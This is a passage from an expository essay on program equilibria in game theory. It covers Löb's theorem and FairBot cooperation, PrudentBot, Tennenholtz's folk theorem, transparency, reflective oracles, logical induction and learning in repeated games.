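2. **(□A and □B) → (A and B).** This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. **□(A and B) → (□A and □B).** If there is a proof that both cooperate, there is a proof for each of them.
4. **□(A and B) → (A and B).** This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. **A and B.** This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

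Since the axioms prove that both programs cooperate, both searches succeed.

Critch and colleagues also explain in words why Löb's theorem works here. Their explanation uses a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." If S has a proof, the programs can prove that it does, and by combining this with S they can prove that both will cooperate. Finding that proof makes them cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is S. This reasoning is a proof of S, so both programs cooperate.

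### Programs with limited time

No computer could run FairBot in this form, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studied a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Löb's original theorem isn't enough for this version, since it could show that a proof exists without showing that the proof is short enough to find.

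Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every *k*, a statement about *k* is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then the axioms prove the statement for every *k* above some threshold. This version requires proofs to be fairly easy to check, and it works because a program can write a large number in few characters. A limit of one billion takes only ten digits, so the proof the programs need grows much more slowly than the limit on its length.

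Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate. If the limit is too low, FairBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that the program cooperates is longer than the limit allows.

Critch's result also applies to programs that aren't copies of each other. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, have a high enough limit, and allow longer proofs for longer opponents, but they can differ in their other details and in how far they search. If Bob's code is too tangled for Ann's FairBot to prove anything useful about it within the limit, however, her program defects, even if his would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues note that the simplest search method, which tries all possible texts in alphabetical order, takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

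The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues consider a program that seems kinder than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", two copies of this program defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that when this program and FairBot meet with the same limit, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Their proof starts from the fact that the two programs are mirror images and so make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot must be the one that defects.

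### Exploiting weaker programs

FairBot fails Binmore's test because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and earn $11. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to fix this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

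The second proof needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, we have to show that FairBot won't find a proof that this program cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that this program cooperates.

This table shows how many dollars a player gets by submitting the program on the left against the program at the top, assuming all searches are long enough.

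| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy-checker | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Copy-checker** | 11 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **PrudentBot** | 11 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

PrudentBot never earns less than FairBot here, but the copy-checker earns more than PrudentBot does when the opponent is a copy of the copy-checker. Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

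In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) checked whether players who choose different designs can still cooperate. He compared FairBot, PrudentBot and two other programs. The third program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The fourth cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move, which avoids the endless loop that two programs can enter when they simulate each other. With suitable settings, every pair of these four programs cooperates and is an equilibrium. None of the four cooperates with the copy-checker.

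### Why "it is rational" would not support this cooperation

The proof that two FairBots cooperate starts from the fact that each is coded to cooperate if there is a proof that the other will. If Ann's program had only the information that Bob's program maximizes his expected payoff, it couldn't derive this fact. On the standard account, it would conclude that Bob's program defects even against a program that provably cooperates, so the argument would fail at line 1.

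Knowing that Bob chose his program rationally also isn't enough for Ann. As the table shows, FairBot and "always defect" are each a best response to themselves, so a rational Bob could submit either, depending on what he expects from Ann.

Barasz and colleagues are careful not to conclude that rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They point out that their setup is artificial, particularly because the players exchange programs with perfect reliability. The symmetry argument for cooperation must assume that rational players choose alike, whereas FairBot needs a proof about the particular program it faces.

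Critch thinks FairBot also poses a problem for causal decision theory. He imagines two FairBots that print their moves at the same moment on separate computers in separate rooms. The second's output can't affect the first's, so a causal reasoner might say the second should print "defect" and take the $11. Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible. If the second program defected, the first would find no proof that it cooperates, and would defect too.

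The players don't have to settle this dispute. Bob submits his program before Ann's program reads it, so his choice causally affects what hers does. Submitting FairBot is then like signing a contract that the other side can see. A causal reasoner who expects Ann to submit FairBot can therefore submit it too, as long as nobody can change a program after submitting it.

### How many outcomes programs can support

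Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs players can get in program equilibria of any finite game. His answer uses each player's *threat point*, the lowest average payoff the others can hold her to with mixed strategies when she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann's threat point is $1, because she can get at most $1 if Bob defects. In the demand game it is zero, because Bob can name 10.

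Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can produce them by each choosing a mixed strategy, and *individually rational* if every player gets at least her threat point. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs in program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games.

The proof extends the copy-checker to any number of players. They all submit the same text, which specifies what each should do if all the programs match. If one player's program differs, the text tells the others how to hold her to her threat point, so she can't gain by deviating alone. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency (2007)* describes the version for repeated games, in which patient players can reach a similar range of payoffs by punishing deviations in later rounds. Programs can punish a deviation even in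 a one-shot game because they read each other before they move.

The two theorems don't cover quite the same payoffs. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet. Ann gets 2 and Bob 1 if they meet at the theatre, Bob gets 2 and Ann 1 if they meet at the stadium, and both get nothing if they go to different places. If they tossed one coin together to choose the place, they would average 1.5 each. They can't get this by each tossing their own coin, because they would sometimes go to different places, so Tennenholtz's theorem excludes it. Fortnow (2008) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Adam Kalai and co-authors proved, in a more general model of commitment, a folk theorem that allows players to coordinate their randomizing.

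Many of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows are unattractive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann could always cooperate while Bob cooperates only 20% of the time, so that she averages $2 and he averages $10.80. If both submit programs that carry out this plan and defect against any other program, Ann can't gain by changing hers, because she would then get $1 at most. In the demand game, both players can even name 3 in equilibrium, leaving $4 unclaimed. Only matching pennies avoids this problem. It is a zero-sum game with a value of 0, so both players average 0 in every program equilibrium.

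### Why full disclosure does not settle the choice

This abundance of equilibria raises an objection to the view that players need to know each other's programs. The programs read each other, but only after the players have submitted them. When Ann chooses her program, she is as uncertain about Bob's as she would be about his move in the original game.

Suppose Ann is choosing between the copy-checker and PrudentBot, and thinks Bob will submit an exact copy of her copy-checker with probability *q* and PrudentBot otherwise. The copy-checker earns her 1 + 9*q* dollars on average and PrudentBot earns her 10 − 9*q*, so she should choose the copy-checker if *q* is above one half. If Bob reasons the same way, they are playing a coordination game, and full disclosure between the programs doesn't help either player decide which program to submit.

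There is a fairly good reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the obvious goal for two players in identical positions, and Oesterheld's result shows that they can reach it without choosing the same design. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the reply is much weaker in games where the players want different outcomes. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games create coordination or bargaining problems without solving them. Oesterheld adds that the robust designs aren't enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for games with any number of players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) also points out that the original proof relies on comparing texts. The proof therefore requires players to agree on a text.

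In the ultimatum game, a proposer's program that reads the responder's program can try to work out how the responder would answer each of the eleven offers. On the classical view, the proposer was supposed to get this information from the responder's rationality. But the responder can leave the proposer with nothing by refusing every offer, and the proposer can leave the responder with nothing by offering $0, so by Tennenholtz's theorem every division of the $10 is possible in a program equilibrium. If the players write their programs to insist on $9 and $5 respectively, both get nothing, even though each program has read the other's code.

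### Descriptions between a label and the code

A player doesn't always need the whole program. The proof for two FairBots uses only the fact that each cooperates if there is a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff, and found that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives then sign a document stating these findings and the conclusion that both will cooperate. The document isn't a contract and adds no penalties. It works only if both institutions have such policies and everybody involved can verify this. Critch and colleagues offer this as an informal analogy, because they hadn't found a proof of Löb's theorem that follows the same simple steps.

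A program could also receive a measurement instead of a fact about the opponent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues describe a model that Oesterheld and co-authors proposed in 2023, in which each program sees a single number measuring how similar the two programs are and uses it to choose a move, or a probability for each move. Unlike the copy-checker, such a program can tolerate small differences between the two programs.

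Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs both cooperate if the number shows that they are similar, and defect otherwise. Bob considers switching to a program that always defects. If the measurement reveals the change with probability *d*, he gets $1 when it does and $11 when it doesn't, for an average of 11 − 10*d* dollars. He gets $10 by keeping his old program, so switching doesn't pay if *d* is above 10%. The measurement can therefore be quite crude, provided that it doesn't also mistake similar programs for different ones. But it has to respond to differences in behaviour rather than in code, because changing a single line can make a cooperative program defect, while translating a program into another language can change every line without changing what it does.

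Duclaux and colleagues study partial information more generally. In their framework, each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map* determines which belief it receives, depending on what the opponent actually submits. If the belief always assigns a probability of 1 to the correct program, the game is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, it carries no information about the opponent's program, and the player is in effect choosing a move.

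They adapt FairBot to this setting. The new version checks each program to which the belief gives some probability, and adds up the probabilities of those it can prove would cooperate if they were certain of facing it. It cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the belief gives 70% to a program that provably cooperates in this way and 30% to one that always defects. FairBot then cooperates if the threshold is 60% and defects if it is 80%. With the 60% threshold, an opponent can now exploit it. If the actual opponent always defects but produces the same belief, FairBot cooperates and its owner gets nothing.

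Duclaux and colleagues prove that if two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that always make those moves form an equilibrium under any transparency map. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore remains an equilibrium however much information each program has about the other.

Whether transparency adds new outcomes depends on what the players can hide. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every move she might want, there is a substitute program that makes that move when it receives that belief, and the opponent's program receives the same belief about the substitute as about the original.

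Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomizes have the same outcomes as those of the original game. For example, suppose Ann's and Bob's programs both cooperate. Ann can replace hers with one that defects but looks the same to Bob's program. His program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates, and she gets $11 instead of $10. Mutual cooperation therefore can't be an equilibrium. In any game, each player's equilibrium move has to be a best response to the other's, since otherwise that player could switch to a better move without the other program detecting it.

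The theorem doesn't apply to full disclosure, because an opponent who can identify every program can tell any substitute from the original. It can still apply when players learn a great deal about each other. Suppose Bob lets Ann test his program on a thousand inputs before they play, but he knows the real game will use a different input. He can submit a program that behaves perfectly in every test and defects in the game. The tests are useful only if his program can't distinguish them from the real game.

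The same reasoning applies to the statement that the opponent is rational. Suppose the only information each program receives is whether the other has the label "rational". If programs with and without the label can make either move on any input they might receive, each player can change its move without the other detecting it. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome without randomizing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coordination game, both good combinations remain possible, and the label doesn't help the players choose between them.

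A label can support cooperation if programs must behave in a certain way to earn it. Suppose an inspector gives it only to programs that cooperate whenever they detect that the opponent has the label too. If Ann and Bob submit programs that pass this inspection and defect against unlabelled opponents, they each get $10, and a player who switches to a program that defects loses the label and gets $1. But a player learns from this label how a program responds to its opponent, which is more than a player learns from the word "rational" in game theory.

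## Whether a rational player's move can be worked out

Even if a description of Bob determines his move, Ann may be unable to work it out. She may have his program but no time to run it, or she may know that only one move is rational for him without knowing which one.

### Uncertainty about what a known program will do

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons why we might be unsure what a computer will output even though we know its algorithm. The output may depend on a coin toss that we didn't see, in which case thinking won't tell us how the coin landed. Or the program may check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, in which case we have all the information we need but haven't done the calculation. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts like this digit, which follow from what we already know.

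Suppose Bob's program in matching pennies calculates a certain digit, then shows heads if it is even and tails if it is odd. Ann has read and understood all the code, but until she calculates the digit herself, she can predict Bob's move no better than a coin toss.

The ordinary rules of probability don't allow for this. They require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. In logic, every statement implies any true statement. If the digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is even", so Ann would have to be as sure that the digit is even as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who always obeys these rules is *logically omniscient*, meaning it already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

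Standard decision theory also assumes logical omniscience. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) give an example in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, restated here in dollars. An agent can take 60 cents, or take a bet that pays $1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The standard advice is to calculate the digit and take the bet if it is 1, but probably no computer could do the calculation. If nobody can predict the digit better than by guessing, taking the 60 cents seems rational, but a theory that assumes logical omniscience can't explain why.

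### An easy prediction and a circular one

A proposer can easily predict that a responder who cares only about money will accept $1, because the responder has seen the offer and only has to compare $1 with $0. In this case, knowing that the responder maximizes its money can be more useful than having its code. The code might be a million lines long and take a year to run, and a proposer who had only the code would have to run it or prove something about it. Predicting the responder's answer from its goal works here because the answer doesn't depend on the proposer's reasoning. This method fails against a logical responder, who chooses a plan according to what the proposer will predict.

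In matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match, each player's best move depends on the other's. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The programs have unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code.

Even then, the two programs can't both predict correctly and choose a best response. One of them must lose, and a program that predicted its loss would have chosen a different move.

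If Ann's and Bob's programs each start by predicting the other in the obvious way, by running it, neither ever outputs a move. Ann's program runs a copy of Bob's, which runs a copy of Ann's, and so on without end.

Simulating more cleverly doesn't help both players. If Bob's program runs all of Ann's and then shows the opposite, it takes more steps than hers. Ann's program would have to take more steps than Bob's to run all of his, so at most one of them can do this, and that one wins. Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a computer can predict an opponent perfectly from its code, but not while also playing against it. He thought perfect rationality was an unattainable ideal in that sense.

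Programs can avoid the endless loop by searching for proofs about each other, which is how two FairBots cooperate. In matching pennies, one player still gets a wrong answer. Suppose that the axioms prove only true statements, and that Ann's program shows heads if it finds a proof that Bob's will show heads, and tails otherwise. Bob's program shows tails if it finds a proof that Ann's will show heads, and heads otherwise.

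Bob's search for a proof that Ann's program shows heads must fail. If it succeeded, Ann's program would show heads, which it does only if it finds a proof that Bob's shows heads. But Bob's would be showing tails, so her program's proof would have a false conclusion. Bob's program therefore shows heads. Ann's could win by showing heads too, but it would first have to prove that Bob's search fails. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so Bob's search would succeed if the axioms were inconsistent. Proving that it fails would therefore prove that the axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Ann's search fails too, so her program shows tails and loses.

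A player can run into a similar contradiction without an opponent. In an example adapted from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent can take either 50 cents or a closed box. The box contains $1 if the agent's program takes the 50 cents when it faces this choice, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the agent knows every logical fact, including what its program will choose. If it knows that it will take the 50 cents, it knows that the box contains $1, so it should take the box. If it knows that it will take the box, it knows that the box is empty, so it should take the 50 cents. Either way, it should take the option it knows it won't take. So no deterministic agent can both know every logical fact and always choose the best option. The box is like an opponent who has predicted the agent correctly, and the contradiction arises just from the agent predicting itself.

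### Reflective oracles

Game theorists avoid the contradiction in matching pennies by letting the players randomize. But if the players are programs, Ann's program still has to work out how often Bob's shows heads while Bob's works out the same about hers. Running Bob's program many times and counting the heads would start the same endless loop.

Fallenstein and colleagues solve this problem with a *reflective oracle*. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they can't compute themselves, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The best-known kind of oracle determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. That wouldn't be enough here, because players who consult an oracle aren't ordinary programs.

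Each question is whether a given program, which outputs 0 or 1, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

This exception prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule allows a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow the rule for all such questions at once. Their proof uses a generalization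 of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the theorem Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

A player with two options can use the oracle to choose between them. It first puts its utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. It then writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) / 2,

where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the expected utilities of option 1 and option 0, given how the other players behave. This probability is above one half exactly when option 1 is better. The player doesn't run the small program. It asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and takes option 1 if the answer is yes.

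In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let heads be option 1. If Bob shows heads with probability *h*, heads is worth *h* to Ann and tails is worth 1 − *h*. Her small program outputs 1 with probability (*h* − (1 − *h*) + 1) / 2, which equals *h*. So Ann is asking whether Bob shows heads more than half the time. By the same calculation, Bob is asking whether Ann shows heads less than half the time.

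If *h* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes to Ann, and she would always show heads. It would then have to answer no to Bob, and he would always show tails, making *h* zero. If *h* were below one half, Ann would always show tails and Bob would always show heads, making *h* one. So *h* must be one half, and the same argument applies to Ann's probability. The oracle therefore answers each player yes half the time, and all the randomness in their moves comes from its answers.

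Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players always play a Nash equilibrium if they judge each act by what it causes and treat an opponent as one more program in their environment. The commenter who argued with AlephNeil in 2010 wanted Player 1 to treat Player 2 this way, and the theorem shows that two players can treat each other this way without contradiction.

Different reflective oracles can lead to different equilibria. For example, in a coordination game that pays each player 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, each player asks the oracle whether A is better.

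| How the oracle answers each player | What the players do | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Both choose A | 2 |
| Always no | Both choose B | 1 |
| Yes with probability 1/3 | Each chooses A with probability 1/3 | 2/3 |

All three oracles follow the rule. If Bob always chooses B, A is worse for Ann, so the correct answer is "no". If he chooses A with probability 1/3, both options are worth the same to her, so the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

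Someone who knows only that Ann and Bob are rational and share a reflective oracle therefore can't tell whether they will choose A or B. Ann and Bob coordinate in the first two rows only because the model gives them the same oracle, and the model doesn't explain why they have that one. For a suitable finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to calculate an oracle's answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game. If that game has several equilibria, which oracle we get can depend on the method used to find one.

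An oracle has much less freedom in the ultimatum game if the responder consults it after seeing the offer. With $10 scaled to 1, an offer of $1 gives the responder's small program a probability of (0.1 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.55, so every reflective oracle makes the responder accept. The probability is exactly one half only for an offer of $0. The proposer's best offer is therefore $0 with some oracles and $1 with others, the same two possibilities that the classical argument leaves.

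### Logical induction

Real players don't have oracles, so they have to guess as well as they can in the time available. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm for this that a computer could run in principle. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements such as "Bob's program outputs heads". It revises these probabilities each day as a slow theorem prover supplies proofs.

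"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the market sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one each day. Once a theorem prover has proved the statement, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents every day after that, without limit. The market's probabilities are bad if they let a trader do this.

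A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to decide on its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or cube. It exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by combining a growing number of traders into one each day and setting prices at which the combined trader can make almost no money.

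Logical inductors often predict the results of calculations long before they could carry them out. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run as its input grows, and no general proof shows that its outputs always stay in this range. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor assigns a probability near 1 by day *n* that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2, even if calculating it would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them. If there is no efficient way to predict late digits of π, a logical inductor also eventually assigns each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

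A logical inductor can learn a rule without being able to work out how the rule applies to a particular case. If exactly three statements in each group of seven are true, the probabilities it assigns to the statements in a group will come to add up to about 3, even while it can't determine which three are true. Similarly, if Ann learns that Bob is rational, she can become confident that his move is a best response to whatever he expects her to do, while remaining unsure what he expects.

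Logical inductors can also handle statements about their own probabilities. An example of such a statement is "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Becoming confident that the claim is true would raise your probability above 80% and make it false, while becoming confident that it is false would lower your probability and make it true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when a logical inductor faces a series of such claims, its probabilities approach 80%, and no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80% they will fall on.

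This result applies to matching pennies. Suppose Ann is a logical inductor that plays a new opponent each day. Each opponent calculates the probability she gives to its showing heads, and shows heads exactly when that probability is below one half. Her probabilities will approach one half, as in the equilibrium. But if she shows heads when her probability is at least one half and tails otherwise, her opponent will always show the opposite side. She will lose every time, although no efficient trader could exploit her beliefs. She could avoid this by tossing a coin that her opponents can't predict.

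All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. A trader can make only a finite amount from a finite number of bad prices, so we could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with any others and it would still be a logical inductor. If Ann plays Bob once, on day 1,000, any probability she gives heads is consistent with the theory.

She also can't calculate, in general, how long to wait before trusting the probabilities. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable statement, a day after which a logical inductor's probability for it would stay above 99%, or above any other level short of 100%. We could then test whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking its probability against the calculated days. If the statement is provable, we eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its probability eventually stays below some level short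 of 100%, so we eventually see it below that level after the day calculated for it. But no program can decide which statements are provable, so no program can calculate these days.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and doesn't provide useful estimates of how much computation a particular task needs. So even if Ann learned that Bob is a logical inductor, she wouldn't know what he could work out before their game.

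### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction is a theory of belief. Turning it into a theory of choice raises the question of what would happen if a program gave an output that it doesn't actually give. Logical decision theory raises the same question. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid it by never assigning a payoff to an option the agent doesn't take.

The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward. It considers many *hypotheses*, each recommending an option in every round and promising a reward for taking it. For example, a hypothesis for the ultimatum game might recommend offering $1 and promise the proposer $9.

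An agent is rational by this standard if it meets two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must gather evidence against it by following its recommendation again and again, and the rewards must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

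Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays the amount it promised and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each one receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again.

This agent can choose between 50 cents and the box without having to decide what the box would have contained if it had chosen differently. One hypothesis recommends taking the 50 cents and predicts a payoff of exactly 50 cents. The prediction is always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's own estimate must be at least 50 cents in all but finitely many rounds. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn at least 50 cents on average. The box is empty whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the 50 cents in nearly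 every round.

If the agent can efficiently find an option that guarantees some amount in each round, it earns at least that much on average in the long run. A responder of this kind that sees every offer therefore accepts nearly all the money it is offered.

But even this standard doesn't ensure that the proposer will offer $1. Suppose the responder refuses every offer below $5. A proposer who meets the standard learns to offer $5 in nearly every round and tries lower offers less and less often. The responder then loses almost nothing on average by refusing them, so it can meet the standard too.

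Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that when two such agents play the same game over and over, each earns at least its *pure maximin* payoff in the long run, the most it can guarantee without randomizing. They also show that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this minimum, there are two agents that meet the standard and whose play comes as close to the pattern as we like.

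In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee $1, so the agents may learn to cooperate in nearly every round or to defect in nearly every round. Each agent tries to maximize only its reward in the current round, so cooperation doesn't depend on a fear of future punishment. In matching pennies, a player who doesn't randomize can't guarantee anything better than a loss. The theorem therefore allows a pattern in which Bob wins about 99% of the rounds, even though Ann would average 0 by tossing a coin.

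The theory constrains play in a single game even less. An agent that meets the standard eventually learns to treat unpredictable binary digits of π as fair coin tosses, but it can bet on the first digit at any odds. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine the right odds for a single bet on Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, so they aim only for good choices in the long run.

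Their results also include a version of the simulation problem. They prove that an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within some time limit must itself take longer than that limit. So if Ann considers every hypothesis that is no harder to compute than Bob's play, her own play is harder to compute than his. Roughly speaking, Bob then can't consider every hypothesis that is no harder to compute than Ann's play.

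### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Yudkowsky has pointed out that we can often predict what a skilled player will achieve without predicting how. Suppose Ann plays chess against a much stronger player. She can't predict all his moves, because then she could make them herself and would be just as strong. But she can be fairly sure that he will beat her.

In principle, backward induction would determine the best play in chess, but there are far too many possible games for anyone to carry it out. So even if common knowledge of rationality determined the result of a chess game, Ann would still be logically uncertain about it, and her opponent's record would be better evidence of the result than the rules.

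Predictions of this sort are most useful when the players' interests are opposed, because Ann loses whatever her opponent gains. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and she gives herself a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing. Playing on is worth −0.8 to her, so she should accept a draw if her opponent offers one. If he doesn't, she can't work out which piece to move just from knowing that he will probably win.

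In matching pennies, if she learns that Bob predicts her better than she predicts him, she still doesn't know which side of the coin he will show next, but she knows that trying to outguess him is a bad idea. She can toss a coin instead and bring her average payoff up to 0.

Knowing that Bob is skilled also helps when the players want the same thing. If Ann knows that Bob is good at predicting her choice in the coordination game that pays 2 or 1, she can choose A and expect him to match it, even if she doesn't follow his reasoning.

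When the players' interests partly conflict, it is harder to choose a move based on knowing that an opponent generally succeeds. In the demand game, Ann may know that Bob usually does well, but he could do well by naming either 5 or 8. Her best response is 5 if he names 5 and 2 if he names 8. If she names 5 and he names 8, both get nothing.

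## Whether rational players can learn to predict each other

Even if Ann can't work out Bob's move from the statement that he is rational, she might learn to predict him by playing him many times. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game round after round and see each other's past moves. A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of moves. Players usually discount later payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, $10 in the next round is worth $9 now.

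### When learning works

The best-known positive result is by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). In their model, each player starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using. After every round, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, shifting probability towards the strategies that made the observed moves most likely. The player always plays to maximize its expected discounted payoff.

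Kalai and Lehrer proved that rational players learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. Play then comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

A player can learn to predict an opponent even if she initially gives his actual strategy a very small probability. Suppose Bob follows a fixed pattern of heads and tails. Ann starts by giving this pattern a probability of 0.1% and the rest to his tossing a fair coin. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the pattern for ten rounds, so her probability for the pattern rises to just over 50% after ten rounds and 99.9% after twenty. If she had started at zero, no amount of evidence would have raised it.

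The theorem doesn't require Ann to know that Bob is rational. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that she doesn't need to know his payoffs either, because she doesn't assume that his strategy is optimal. She can learn to predict an irrational Bob just as well if her prior includes his strategy.

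For both players to be rational, however, each one's best response has to be among the strategies the other considers possible. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example where this works. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob each believe that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. They also consider it possible that the other will never defect first. With the payoffs used above, if Ann is sure that Bob will first defect in round 10, she does best to start defecting in round 9, unless she cares very little about the next round. This response belongs to the same family of strategies, and so does her best response to any other beliefs about which of these strategies Bob is using. The players therefore end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

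The example no longer works if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the original family of strategies. Ann might now want to defect once and then cooperate again to find out whether Bob will forgive her. Neither tit for tat nor any strategy in the original family does this, so Bob's prior would no longer include her strategy. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

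### Why broad beliefs exclude the best responses to them

Ann can't prepare for every strategy Bob could use. Whatever rule she uses to forecast his next move from the history, he has a strategy that plays the move she thinks less likely, as the logical inductor's opponents did in matching pennies. Her forecast is then off by at least one half in every round. So whatever her prior, there are some strategies she can't predict, and we need a reason to think that Bob's isn't one of them.

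Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, describes a natural attempt to have rational players learn to predict each other, which fails. Ann and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, and Ann wins a round if the coins match. She is sure that Bob shows heads with the same probability in every round, but she doesn't know the probability, and Bob thinks the same about her. If Ann starts with every probability equally likely and sees six heads in ten rounds, she gives heads a probability of 7/12 in the next round, so she shows heads for certain. If Bob shows tails often enough later, she will switch to tails for certain. Neither player ever uses the kind of strategy the other is sure they use. As Nachbar puts it, each player seems certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

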